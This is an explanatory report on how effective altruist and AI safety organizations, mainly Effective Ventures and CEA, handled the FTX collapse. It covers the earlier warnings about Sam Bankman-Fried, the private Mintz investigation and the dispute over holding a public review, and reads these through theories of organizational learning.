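# How effective altruist and AI safety organizations responded to the FTX collapse, and what they learned

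## FTX, effective altruism and what organizational learning means

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, for a time the second largest in the world, that went bankrupt in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent billions of dollars of customers' money. He was the best-known donor to effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement, and earlier that year he had become a large new funder of AI safety work. The collapse left charities in both fields with unpaid grants, legal claims from the bankrupt company and, in some cases, leaders who had worked closely with him. Over the next four years these organizations commissioned investigations, responded to a regulator, replaced trustees, rewrote rules and returned money. They also argued, often bitterly, about what they should have noticed.

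### The movement and its organizations

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. EA's adherents compare causes as well as charities, and most have chosen to focus on global poverty, the treatment of farm animals, or catastrophes, notably from AI, that could cripple or end civilization. Some also concluded that people who are good at making money could do more good by taking a high-paying job and donating what they earn than by working for a charity, an approach they call "earning to give". MacAskill suggested the idea to Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried went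 to work on Wall Street, founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and opened FTX in 2019.

In 2022 many of the movement's organizations operated through Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American. EV was a fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent its legal status and administration to projects that were not charities themselves. It had about a dozen projects, including Giving What We Can, the careers service 80,000 Hours, the grantmaker EA Funds, the Centre for the Governance of AI, BlueDot Impact (which teaches courses on AI safety) and Wytham Abbey (a conference venue near Oxford). These looked like separate organizations but were legally part of EV, so a grant from FTX to one project was a grant to EV, and a claim over that grant threatened all the others. Neither charity had a chief executive when FTX failed, and volunteer trustees made the major decisions.

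The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, was another of the projects. Before 2022 the whole umbrella organization had the same name, so in older documents the name can refer to either.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was separate from EV. It was and still is the largest grantmaker close to EA, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Until 2022, no other donor gave nearly as much to the causes EA favors. Bankman-Fried seemed about to change that. In February 2022, his company's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, opened a grant program called the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The foundation announced that it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year.

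The people running the new fund came from the existing network. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Both men were also trustees of EV while it was taking FTX money. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report on EV's British arm by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, describes the two roles without naming the men. The Commission thought the overlap made it unclear which body they were acting for at any given time, but it found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The arrangement also made later inquiry harder, because EV had to exclude the people who probably knew the donor best from every decision about him.

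### The collapse and the criminal case

Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits separate and would not use them, but he moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda. According to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he directed colleagues to change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, and he had false financial statements prepared for Alameda's lenders. He used the money for investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's debts.

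The scheme could last only while customers did not all want their money at once. In early November 2022, the trade publication CoinDesk published an Alameda balance sheet that, as Fortune (2024) recounted, seemed to show that the firm relied too heavily on FTT, a token FTX had created. The price of such a token depends on confidence in the company that issued it, so it is worth least when its owner most needs it. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy along with its affiliates.

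The Future Fund's team and MacAskill had resigned the day before. In a joint letter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, they wrote that the fund probably could not honor many of the grants it had promised, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leadership.

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried that December at the United States' request. In November 2023, a New York jury convicted him on two counts of wire fraud and five of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, securities fraud, commodities fraud or money laundering. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

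Bankman-Fried has so far failed to overturn the verdict. On 28 April 2026 Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had prepared himself and had by then tried to withdraw, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he petitioned the Supreme Court in September to review both the conviction and the forfeiture. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. The request was on the Justice Department's website in June, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). He applied for a "pardon after completion of sentence", although he is still serving his sentence. The newsletter writer Molly White explains in *Second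 Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that such a pardon would restore rights such as voting without shortening his time in prison. Both the petition and the pardon request appeared to be still pending in early December 2026.

His main argument, which bears on what anyone could learn from the affair, is that FTX always had more assets than debts and that a sudden wave of withdrawals brought it down. Some of its investments turned out very well, above all a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and the proceeds helped to repay customers. Jeffrey Fisher, a veteran Supreme Court lawyer, goes further in remarks to CNN that appear in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026). He argues that the victims did not actually lose money and that the trial rules kept the defendant from making this clear.

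The appeals judges thought the point was irrelevant. They relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that held that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money commits fraud, whether or not he intends the victim to end up poorer. Under that rule, the crime was complete "as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, according to the opinion, quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

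If FTX had been an honest exchange that suffered a run, the natural lesson for the charities would have been not to promise multi-year budgets based on a volatile fortune. That lesson still applies, but the fraud also raises questions about how the movement judged Sam Bankman-Fried, who had doubts about him, and what became of those doubts.

### What it means for an organization to learn

People in an organization can learn a great deal from a disaster while the organization learns nothing, because they leave or keep their conclusions to themselves and its procedures stay the same. Chris Argyris of Harvard and Donald Schön of MIT made this problem central to their book *Organizational Learning* (1978). They defined learning as detecting and correcting errors, which they described as mismatches between what people intended and what happened. For the organization to learn, its members have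 to build the correction into something that outlasts them, such as a rule, a record or a shared understanding of how the organization works.

Argyris and Schön then distinguished two kinds of correction. In *single-loop learning*, people fix the error but keep their aims and assumptions. Argyris's usual example was a thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever a room falls below the set temperature. In *double-loop learning*, people also question those aims and assumptions, as when someone asks why the room should be at 68 degrees. After FTX, EV began to check the background of every donor above a certain size. This was a single-loop change, because the charity still wanted large donors and only screened them better. Its later decision to stop being an umbrella organization and spin off its projects as separate organizations looks more like double-loop learning, because it called EV's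 own purpose into question.

Double-loop learning goes deeper than single-loop learning, but it is not necessarily better. Professional investors with money at stake believed the same lies as the charities did. If a competent fraud could have fooled almost anyone, modest repairs may be the right response, and rethinking all of the movement's values would be an overreaction. Whether FTX exposed a fault in EA's assumptions or only in its procedures is one of the main disputes about the collapse, and the distinction between single- and double-loop learning does not settle it.

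Argyris and Schön also drew a distinction that is more useful for judging reforms, between *espoused theory*, how people say they act, and *theory-in-use*, which an observer infers from what they do. The two often differ even when nobody is lying. A conflict-of-interest policy is only espoused theory until someone acts on it, for example by leaving a meeting where they have a conflict.

In the 1980s, Argyris developed the idea of the *defensive routine* to explain why intelligent people fail to correct errors that many of them can see. A defensive routine is a policy or habit that protects people from embarrassment or threat and, in doing so, keeps them from finding its cause. In a typical case, a manager gives a mixed message and acts as if it were clear. Nobody may discuss the inconsistency, and soon nobody may discuss the fact that it is off limits. People can take part without bad faith,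 and they usually think they are being tactful or prudent. After the FTX collapse, EV's restriction on what its staff and trustees could say in public is the obvious candidate. It rested on legal advice and had a legitimate purpose, but a rule that protects a charity in court can still work as a defensive routine.

Even if everyone were perfectly candid, FTX would also be hard to learn from because it happened only once. "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes two ways organizations can learn from rare events. They can study the single event in finer detail and collect interpretations from people who saw it from different positions. They can also enlarge the sample with events that almost happened ("near-histories") or might have happened ("hypothetical histories"). For FTX, the closest thing to a near-history is the 2018 dispute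 at Alameda, when a group of early staff left.

Near-histories can support opposite conclusions, though. People can see a near-collision between two aircraft as proof of danger or as proof that the safeguards work. March and his colleagues therefore judged learning by two standards. It is reliable if people come to share a stable, public understanding of what happened, and valid if that understanding helps them predict and control what comes next. Learning can meet one standard without the other. For example, a movement could agree unanimously that the lesson of FTX was to avoid donors with cryptocurrency fortunes, yet be unprepared for a different kind of donor.

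### Blame and the blameless postmortem

Here, a postmortem means a written review of what happened, why, and what should change. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew and the pressures they were under, and look for the conditions that made the mistake easy to make. A trial, by contrast, determines who did what, what they knew and whether they broke the law. An internal misconduct inquiry covers similar questions under looser rules. Such an inquiry gives everyone involved a reason to say as little as possible, and it can end once investigators have identified a culprit or cleared the suspects.

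Aviation is the standard model of organizational learning. The international rules for accident investigation, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention the sole objective and keep the investigation separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. The investigating state has to publish its final report, and a state that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply with what it has done or why it has done nothing. American law bars litigants from using the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, in a suit for damages. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and in return the aviation regulator waives penalties for most inadvertent violations. Pilots' candor owes much more to these protections than to any special virtue.

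Aviation's model of blameless review does not fit Bankman-Fried, who acted deliberately. Aviation itself makes this exception, and the FBI takes over from the safety board when a crash looks like an intentional crime. The model fits the charities better, since nobody has shown that they knew of the fraud, and the interesting question about them is how careful people came to rely so heavily on him. But the charities had none of aviation's legal protection, so anyone trying to recover money from them could have used a frank account of who had worried about the donor, and when, as evidence. There is also a fair objection of principle. Trustees and chief executives hold their posts on condition that they exercise judgment. Whether a particular leader should keep the post is a question about responsibility, which a blameless review leaves out by design, so someone has to ask it separately.

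Taken together, the theory and the aviation rules suggest four questions to ask about each thing the organizations did after November 2022.

1. *What facts were established?* The answer depends on what the investigators set out to discover. "Nobody knew of the fraud" and "nobody had reason to distrust him" are different findings, and evidence for one may say little about the other.

2. *Who could read them?* Facts that only a board and its lawyers have seen may improve that board's decisions. They cannot give a wider movement the shared understanding that March and his colleagues had in mind, and outsiders have no means of checking them.

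3. *What changed in practice?* New policies are easy to count. It is harder, and more informative, to find out whether people now turn down money, declare conflicts or pass on a concern when previously they would not have.

4. *Has the change been tested?* A donor check proves little while every donor is small or plainly respectable. The test comes when a very large gift arrives from someone whom the people doing the checking like and admire.

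## The warnings about Bankman-Fried before the collapse

Bankman-Fried had close ties to CEA years before he was a billionaire. He gave money to CEA and 80,000 Hours while he was a trader at the Wall Street firm Jane Street, as MacAskill recalled in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. In 2017 Bankman-Fried worked at CEA for about two months as director of development, then left to start Alameda. He sat on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019, so he was still a trustee when the movement's leaders received complaints about him in 2018 from people they knew.

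### The walkout at Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They meant to give half the profits to EA causes, according to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. The first investors and employees were all effective altruists. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism*, drawing on Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, reports that he hired this way because cryptocurrency is easy to steal and he needed staff he could trust. Alameda relied on shared values in place of some of the controls that an ordinary trading firm would have had.

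By early 2018 Alameda was losing money. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. That April four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused the next day. All four left, and so did about half of the 30 employees.

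In a planning document for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, the executives accused Bankman-Fried of gross negligence, knowingly breaking agreements with creditors, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They also believed he had gone back on a deal that would have left him with 40% of the company. Two people told the magazine that he had registered himself as its sole owner.

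Bankman-Fried declined, through a lawyer, to answer the magazine's questions. He had earlier told a newspaper that the staff left because of personal disputes and their own low productivity, and that Alameda later dealt with the accounting and risk problems they had raised (Gideon Lewis-Kraus, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, New Yorker, 2022).

The people who left Alameda disagree about what the dispute concerned. Mac Aulay said she resigned partly over "risk management and business ethics". Ben West, who spent about three months there, remembers mostly bad management. He wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023) that Bankman-Fried never prepared for their one-on-one meetings and played video games during them. But West thought Bankman-Fried had treated him fairly. Alameda paid him for equity that was not yet in writing, let him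 tell recruits not to join, and did not ask him to sign a non-disparagement clause. He was at least 80% confident that the ownership story was more complicated than the magazine made it look. He thought he could plausibly have made a better prediction about the bad accounting.

Some later accounts give more weight to the roughly $4 million that Alameda had lost track of and that Bankman-Fried allegedly did not want to disclose to investors. West checked the agenda for the resignation meeting and found no mention of this, though he acknowledged that some colleagues may have been concerned about it. Someone asking around in 2018 could therefore have concluded that Bankman-Fried was dishonest or that he was a hopeless manager, depending on whom they asked.

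### What CEA did about it

According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. The magazine's sources said at least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. By the end of 2018, senior figures were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board, and one of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because EV's investigation was still under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

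CEA may have formally looked into concerns about Bankman-Fried once or twice. In 2018 its trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and took no action, according to a person quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). Someone contacted by investigators told TIME about an internal investigation in 2019, which MacAskill helped conduct. Each report relies on one anonymous source, and both could describe the same episode, with one of the dates wrong. CEA declined to comment on the first report and did not respond to questions about the second. Neither outlet reported any findings.

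MacAskill (2024) gave his own account of Bankman-Fried's seat on CEA's board in a footnote to *Personal reflections on FTX*. After the walkout, MacAskill asked the investor most closely involved in the dispute whether CEA should remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor said there was no need. A CEA employee then suggested that Bankman-Fried leave the board, because he brought it no particular skills or diversity and CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. CEA started to reform the board in mid-2019, and Bankman-Fried agreed to step down.

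If that is the whole story, the matter ended without anyone deciding whether the complaints were true. People who joined CEA later, or who had to decide in 2021 whether to work with Bankman-Fried, had no written judgment and could rely only on what colleagues remembered.

### The message of July 2022

Four months before the collapse, a member of a private Slack group for senior EA figures relayed a remark from a government official, who had been investigating someone for a crime and realized that this person was on CEA's board "or run EA or something". The official meant Bankman-Fried, who had left the board three years earlier. The member added that Bankman-Fried had a reputation in some circles for regularly breaking laws to make money, and that this reputation might get "much, much worse".

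A participant told Lewis-Kraus that the warnings drew little response, mostly thanks for raising them. The next day the group discussed inviting Barack Obama to a conference, and MacAskill proposed Bankman-Fried as moderator of his panel. MacAskill told the magazine that he did not recall seeing the warnings and had no idea of any fraud. Lewis-Kraus could not confirm that a federal investigation existed that July, and he thought most members of the group would have found the rumor nearly impossible to check.

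The sender had called the matter a "major PR vulnerability" and assumed that people who worked on public relations were already dealing with it. This made the warning easy to ignore, because people tend to leave public relations problems to someone else until a journalist calls. An organization that hears that an official suspects its largest new donor of a crime has reason to find out more, even if the first inquiry leads nowhere.

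### Where the accounts conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over what MacAskill heard in 2018. In his 2024 post, he wrote that the people who left described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down when he could have accepted a lower return. These complaints all concern competence or appetite for risk. TIME's sources say MacAskill also heard complaints about honesty, the ownership of the company and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. A commenter under the post pointed out the difference and asked whether MacAskill had heard any ethical concerns, but MacAskill did not answer in the thread.

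The two accounts of Bankman-Fried's relationships are hard to reconcile, and somebody has misremembered or is wrong about who was told. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he first heard of one in mid-2022, with someone who was "not even really an employee", and that he had not heard anything bad about it. TIME's sources say people repeatedly told him and Beckstead about such relationships.

MacAskill's and TIME's accounts also differ somewhat on timing. MacAskill wrote that he heard about the dispute only afterwards, while TIME reported that the warnings began in the weeks before the April confrontation. But TIME was describing what several people told three men over a period of months, and it did not say that MacAskill was among the first to hear.

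Bouscal also alleged that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018 and took Bankman-Fried's side. Bouscal was not on the call, but she was waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport and spoke to her straight afterwards. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he did not remember threatening anyone. He said he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation was heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate. MacAskill remembered the conversation as being about something other than the Alameda dispute.

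MacAskill showed an earlier draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate. This is decent evidence of what those people thought, but weaker evidence of what Mac Aulay told him, because MacAskill did not name his readers. The emails and any records of a CEA review could settle much of this, which is one reason some members of the movement later called for a public inquiry. In either version, MacAskill had heard serious complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran a company well before agreeing to advise Bankman-Fried's foundation.

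### Why the warnings lost force

Most of the people who left Alameda had not only complained but also predicted that the company would fail. Instead it prospered, and by the end of 2021 FTX was worth tens of billions of dollars and had investments from well-known venture capital firms such as Sequoia. MacAskill concluded that those who left had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured, and he thought many of them had come to the same view.

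One of Bankman-Fried's former employees wrote in 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about him before the collapse, and would have described him as miserable to work under but no worse than other successful businesspeople. Others who had held grievances against him advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX. MacAskill does not remember any of the former Alameda people he spoke to in 2022 raising concerns with him.

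Doubting the people who had left was reasonable up to a point, because FTX's success refuted their prediction that Bankman-Fried would soon go broke. But that success was poor evidence on whether he kept honest books. A fast-growing company can make money without a proper ledger, and a fraud can look prosperous until customers try to withdraw their money. Because the people who left had been wrong about the business, others gave less weight to everything else they had said, and so did they.

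By March 2022, confidence had recovered enough that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%. One insider, who posts as Jonas V, was more worried. After MacAskill's post appeared, he checked his logs and found that he had put the yearly risk of customers losing funds at 10% in November 2021 and had cut it to 5% by March 2022. He had been thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

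He said he had become more confident because FTX had survived a crash in the crypto markets, Sequoia had invested, and the company had passed an audit. These were understandable reasons, but all three depended on FTX's accounts being roughly accurate.

A single failure cannot show that 1.3% was a bad forecast, since events with a 1.3% chance sometimes happen. The higher estimates, however, gave charities reason to be cautious about multi-year budgets, even if they did not suspect a crime. If the risk had stayed at 5% a year, the chance of at least one such loss over four years would have been nearly a fifth. At 10% a year, it would have been about a third.

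### Money, and nobody in charge of concerns

In a comment on MacAskill's post, a user called huw gave a less flattering explanation for the silence. Huw argued that the leavers' later friendliness proved nothing, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. People's salaries depended on not knowing or spreading bad news, and huw thought this incentive usually works without any deliberate cover-up. TIME reported that the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in less than nine months, including $13.9 million to CEA.

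I̶ncentives explain some of this behavior better than the rest.

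## The private Mintz investigation and the dispute over a public review

Much of the evidence of who had heard what about Bankman-Fried was in private emails, chat logs and people's memories. Shortly after FTX failed, EV hired the law firm Mintz to examine EV's part of this evidence. The investigation took most of a year, and EV published one finding from it. In 2024 a former trustee and several other members of the movement asked for a broader inquiry with public results, and the chief executive of CEA explained why he did not want to pay for one.

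### What Mintz did and what EV published

Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the New York office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. He wrote in a statement to the EA community that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people who knew about EV's dealings with FTX and Alameda (Halperin 2023). The team finished in September 2023. Legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting EV staff time.

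Zach Robinson became chief executive of EV's American arm in January 2023 and of CEA about a year later. In October 2024 he listed three reasons for the investigation, to which different people at EV had given different weight:

- EV did not know what the FTX estate (the bankrupt company under court supervision) might sue over, and it needed the facts to defend itself.
- The Charity Commission looks more favorably on charities that investigate their own problems.
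- EV wanted to know whether anyone there had taken part in wrongdoing, or had done anything else that should count against their holding an influential position.

EV announced the result on 13 December 2023, along with its settlement with the estate and its plan to break itself up. According to Robinson's *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. Halperin confirmed this the next day. He added that the trial supported this finding, because three of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues, who had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, testified that only they and he had known.

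This is good evidence that nobody at EV knew about the crime, but it also makes the finding less informative than it sounds. If only four people knew, Mintz would have reached the same conclusion about almost any charity, investor or FTX employee, however careful or careless. EV had also wanted to know whether anyone's conduct, even if not criminal, should count against them, but it has never published an answer. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mintz thought a trustee had ignored a warning, or even whether EV asked Mintz about that.

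Robinson gave two reasons for publishing nothing more. Some witnesses had not agreed to let EV reveal what they said in confidence. Publication could also end EV's legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court, because a client can lose that right by sharing them. Most lawyers would probably have given the same advice. But in American law, privilege protects what clients and lawyers tell each other, not the underlying facts. EV could have written its own account of events, such as when its trustees discussed Bankman-Fried. That would have carried some legal risk, but EV would not have had to hand over the Mintz report.

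Members of the EA Forum disagreed about what to infer from the silence. One argued that a corrupt organization would have been afraid to commission such a report, since anyone who read it could later blow the whistle with solid evidence. A commenter who posts as Jason replied that people fear an investigation only if they think the results will get out. He guessed that no more than 10 to 15 people at EV had seen the full report, nearly all of them insiders, and that EV would have announced it if Mintz had cleared it of negligence. But the regulator's inquiry was still open, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing even a favorable opinion.

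### Kagan's resignation and the demand for a public review

Rebecca Kagan was a trustee of EV's American arm during the crisis and resigned in 2023. In *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023), EV attributed her resignation to disagreements with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months, and said she planned to say more in public. She then decided not to, partly because it was very hard on her and she did not think it would make a difference.

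In April 2024 she gave a short explanation after all, in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024). She alleged that some EA leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, then took no interest in reforms or investigations once the fraud came out. She called for an external investigation of the movement's mistakes, with published results, and for someone to establish who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for. She thought the Mintz investigation was no substitute because it was narrow and mainly concerned EV's legal exposure.

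Kagan named no one and gave no examples, so readers could not check her account. But she had sat on the board while it handled the crisis, and she supported its decisions to repay the estate and break up EV. Robinson replied under her post that he had contacted her and would respond properly when he had time. He was about six weeks into his job at CEA and had just started a planned six-week break.

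Ozzie Gooen, who had worked in a small group studying possible reforms to EA, did not have the impression that many other trustees or executives shared her criticisms. In a comment on *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024), he guessed that most people who left boards were simply worn out.

At about the same time as Kagan's post, Rob Bensinger's *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024) asked whether anyone was paying for an independent investigation of how the movement had dealt with Bankman-Fried and what it should do differently. Bensinger worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Within days, CEA staff, Kagan and Oliver Habryka all told him that there was no such investigation and no plan for one. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization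 behind the forum LessWrong. He had spent about a year and a half trying to persuade people to hold an inquiry and had found little interest among the leadership.

Bensinger corrected several of his statements. He had described the Mintz investigation as purely about legal risk. After further conversations, he thought that its main goal was to limit EV's legal exposure but that the lawyers had covered somewhat more, possibly including conflict-of-interest policies. He had also written that Julia Wise, a CEA employee, had been calling for an investigation. She told him that she had only listed it as a possible project, although the list's heading was "Projects and programs we'd like to see".

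He also softened his account of Habryka's evidence. He first wrote that Habryka had seen documents in which CEA employees explicitly said the legal investigation did not help with reflection and reform. He later revised this to say that Habryka believed, based on documents and conversations, that most people at CEA held that view. The testimony is still relevant, but it is one critic's summary of documents that nobody else has published.

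The corrections make EV look slightly better, and they are consistent with the purposes Robinson later listed. They also show that half a year after Mintz had finished, people who followed EA closely were still piecing together the scope of its work from private conversations, because EV had not published what it had asked the firm to do.

The most detailed case for a review came in July 2024 from someone posting as AnonymousEAForumAccount. The poster thought it extremely unlikely that any EA leader knew of the fraud or should have anticipated it, but complained that leaders had not been open about Bankman-Fried's ties to their organizations. By May 2017, 80,000 Hours listed him as one of four people who had given it more than £100,000. It had raised about £1 million in total by the end of 2016, so he had supplied about a tenth of its income before he traded cryptocurrency. The poster did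 not think it was wrong to accept the money. But it gave the people who later heard complaints about him a reason to think well of him, and the poster had found no mention of it in the reflections that 80,000 Hours and its leaders published after the collapse.

The dossier contains long lists of open questions, including these:

- Who saw the Slack message of July 2022, and did anyone act on it?
- Did CEA assess Bankman-Fried in 2018 or 2019, and if so, how?
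- What checks did Beckstead or others make when they set up the Future Fund, and what checks did EV make before accepting its money? Did EV follow the guidelines it had reportedly adopted after an earlier donor, who also ran an offshore crypto exchange, got into legal trouble?
- How much did people in EA know about the links between FTX and Alameda?
- What did EV ask Mintz to examine, and did anything change as a result?
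- Has any leader lost a job or received a reprimand over FTX?

### Why leaders did not commission one

Kagan attributed the lack of a review to leaders' indifference. Bensinger soon heard a milder explanation from someone who had been involved in the movement's response to the collapse, and he relayed it in the discussion under Kagan's statement. This person said that it is hard to investigate a sensitive subject fairly across many organizations, and that law firms are poorly suited to the kind of inquiry that would help. The person also said that lawyers were telling people not to talk, that some important meetings had taken place under confidentiality rules, and that no investigator could promise secrecy if a court might later demand the notes. The people who would have had to organize a review were, by this account, already exhausted.

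Many leaders also thought they knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting. They saw little point in putting much effort into an inquiry that might fail and, if it succeeded, would confirm what they already believed. Bensinger's source thought the wish to protect reputations had little to do with their reluctance.

This account is anonymous, second-hand and was about a year old when Bensinger posted it, though he vouched for the person's honesty. Gooen had a similar impression, that leaders at Open Philanthropy and CEA saw no great mystery in the affair and did not expect it to happen again. The explanation is plausible, but it only accounts for why the leaders were not curious. Everyone else still did not know what had happened, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded that if leaders know, they should tell people. A defensive routine in Argyris's sense also does not require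 bad faith, because busy people who each have a sensible reason to leave an awkward subject alone can keep an organization from examining it for years.

A CEA employee later gave Bensinger another reason. The Charity Commission was still investigating EV's British arm, and if a staff member wrote frankly for an audience with unusually high standards, the regulator might think something much worse had happened. This concern ended later in 2024, when EV announced in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* that the case was over.

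Other members opposed a review because they doubted that it would teach anyone much. One commenter under Kagan's post argued that the warnings about Bankman-Fried were essentially rumors, and that rumors are a poor way to detect fraud. A bank that relied mainly on its executives hearing gossip, the commenter argued, would not fix the problem by training them to listen better. On this view, EA should focus on proper controls instead of the history, for example by persuading companies founded to fund EA causes to adopt parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate accounting and disclosure.

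Habryka accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought EA's leaders still relied on rumor as their main protection against bad actors, and that a careful account of how it had failed would be one of the best ways to persuade them to replace it. Another participant objected to the word "rumor" because some of the people who complained in 2018 had worked with Bankman-Fried and said they had seen dishonesty firsthand.

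Habryka has the stronger argument on one point, because organizations rarely take on expensive controls without a clear picture of what went wrong, and in 2024 many of EA's leaders thought little remained to explain. The commenter may still be right that EA needs formal controls whatever a review might find.

Opponents also pointed out that professional investors had missed the fraud. Habryka and Jason both thought this comparison was misleading. An investor loses no more to a fraud than to a failed business, so a fund hoping for very high returns has little reason to worry about fraud in particular. A charity that accepts stolen money faces legal claims and reputational damage that it would mostly avoid if an honest donor went broke. Charities therefore had more reason than investors to check FTX, though they had much less access to its books.

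### Robinson's case against a public investigation

Robinson set out his objections in October 2024. He had joined EV after the collapse, so he was not defending his own earlier decisions, although as head of CEA he might have had to pay for an inquiry into its past. He distinguished two aims. Some people wanted to restore trust, by finding out who was at fault and assuring everyone else that nothing important remained hidden. Others wanted to improve the movement's practices, perhaps through a blameless postmortem. He doubted that an investigation would achieve either aim, for reasons that can be set out in five steps:

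1. Journalists, authors and the criminal trial have already brought out a great deal, so an investigator could add something new only by getting information that individuals hold privately.
2. Many of those individuals have legal or reputational reasons not to cooperate.
3. To persuade them, the investigator would have to promise to report only in general and anonymous terms.
4. A report of that kind could not show skeptics that the work was thorough and impartial.
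5. No investigator would be credible to everyone. Skeptics would distrust anyone from an established EA organization, and an outsider would struggle to produce conclusions that the movement's members found convincing.

Some new facts could be found without private witnesses, because several of the dossier's questions concern records. EV and CEA should be able to find out from their own files whether trustees reviewed Bankman-Fried in 2018, what checks they made on the Future Fund's money and what they asked Mintz to do. Robinson noticed that people who asked him for an investigation often did not know how much was already public. The information was scattered, so he compiled a list of links. This is also a reason to write a history from public sources, which would need no confidential witnesses and would give members a common account to argue about.

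The claim is stronger on questions of trust. Whether MacAskill heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018 depends largely on what was said in private conversations, and he and TIME's sources already disagree about that.

Commenters on the dossier disagreed about whether witnesses would talk. One imagined being a witness and expected it to be unpleasant, embarrassing and perhaps disastrous for their reputation. Others thought people would want to give their side of the story, or would worry about how a refusal might look. But these motives work only if each witness expects others to talk, so everyone may wait for someone else to go first. Investigators usually get around this with pressure. An employer can threaten to dismiss staff who refuse to cooperate, and a sports league can penalize a team. Private donors could pay for an inquiry into EA, but only the heads of EA organizations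 could apply that kind of pressure.

Witnesses' willingness to talk therefore depends partly on the leaders who cite their reluctance. Mintz interviewed dozens of people with EV's backing. In the same discussion, a former EV board member wrote that they could address several of the dossier's questions and would prefer to tell an investigator who would take responsibility for deciding what to publish. An investigation would have made it easier for this person to talk, though others might not have followed. Still, the legal danger had receded by the time Robinson wrote, since EV had settled with the estate and the regulator had finished its work.

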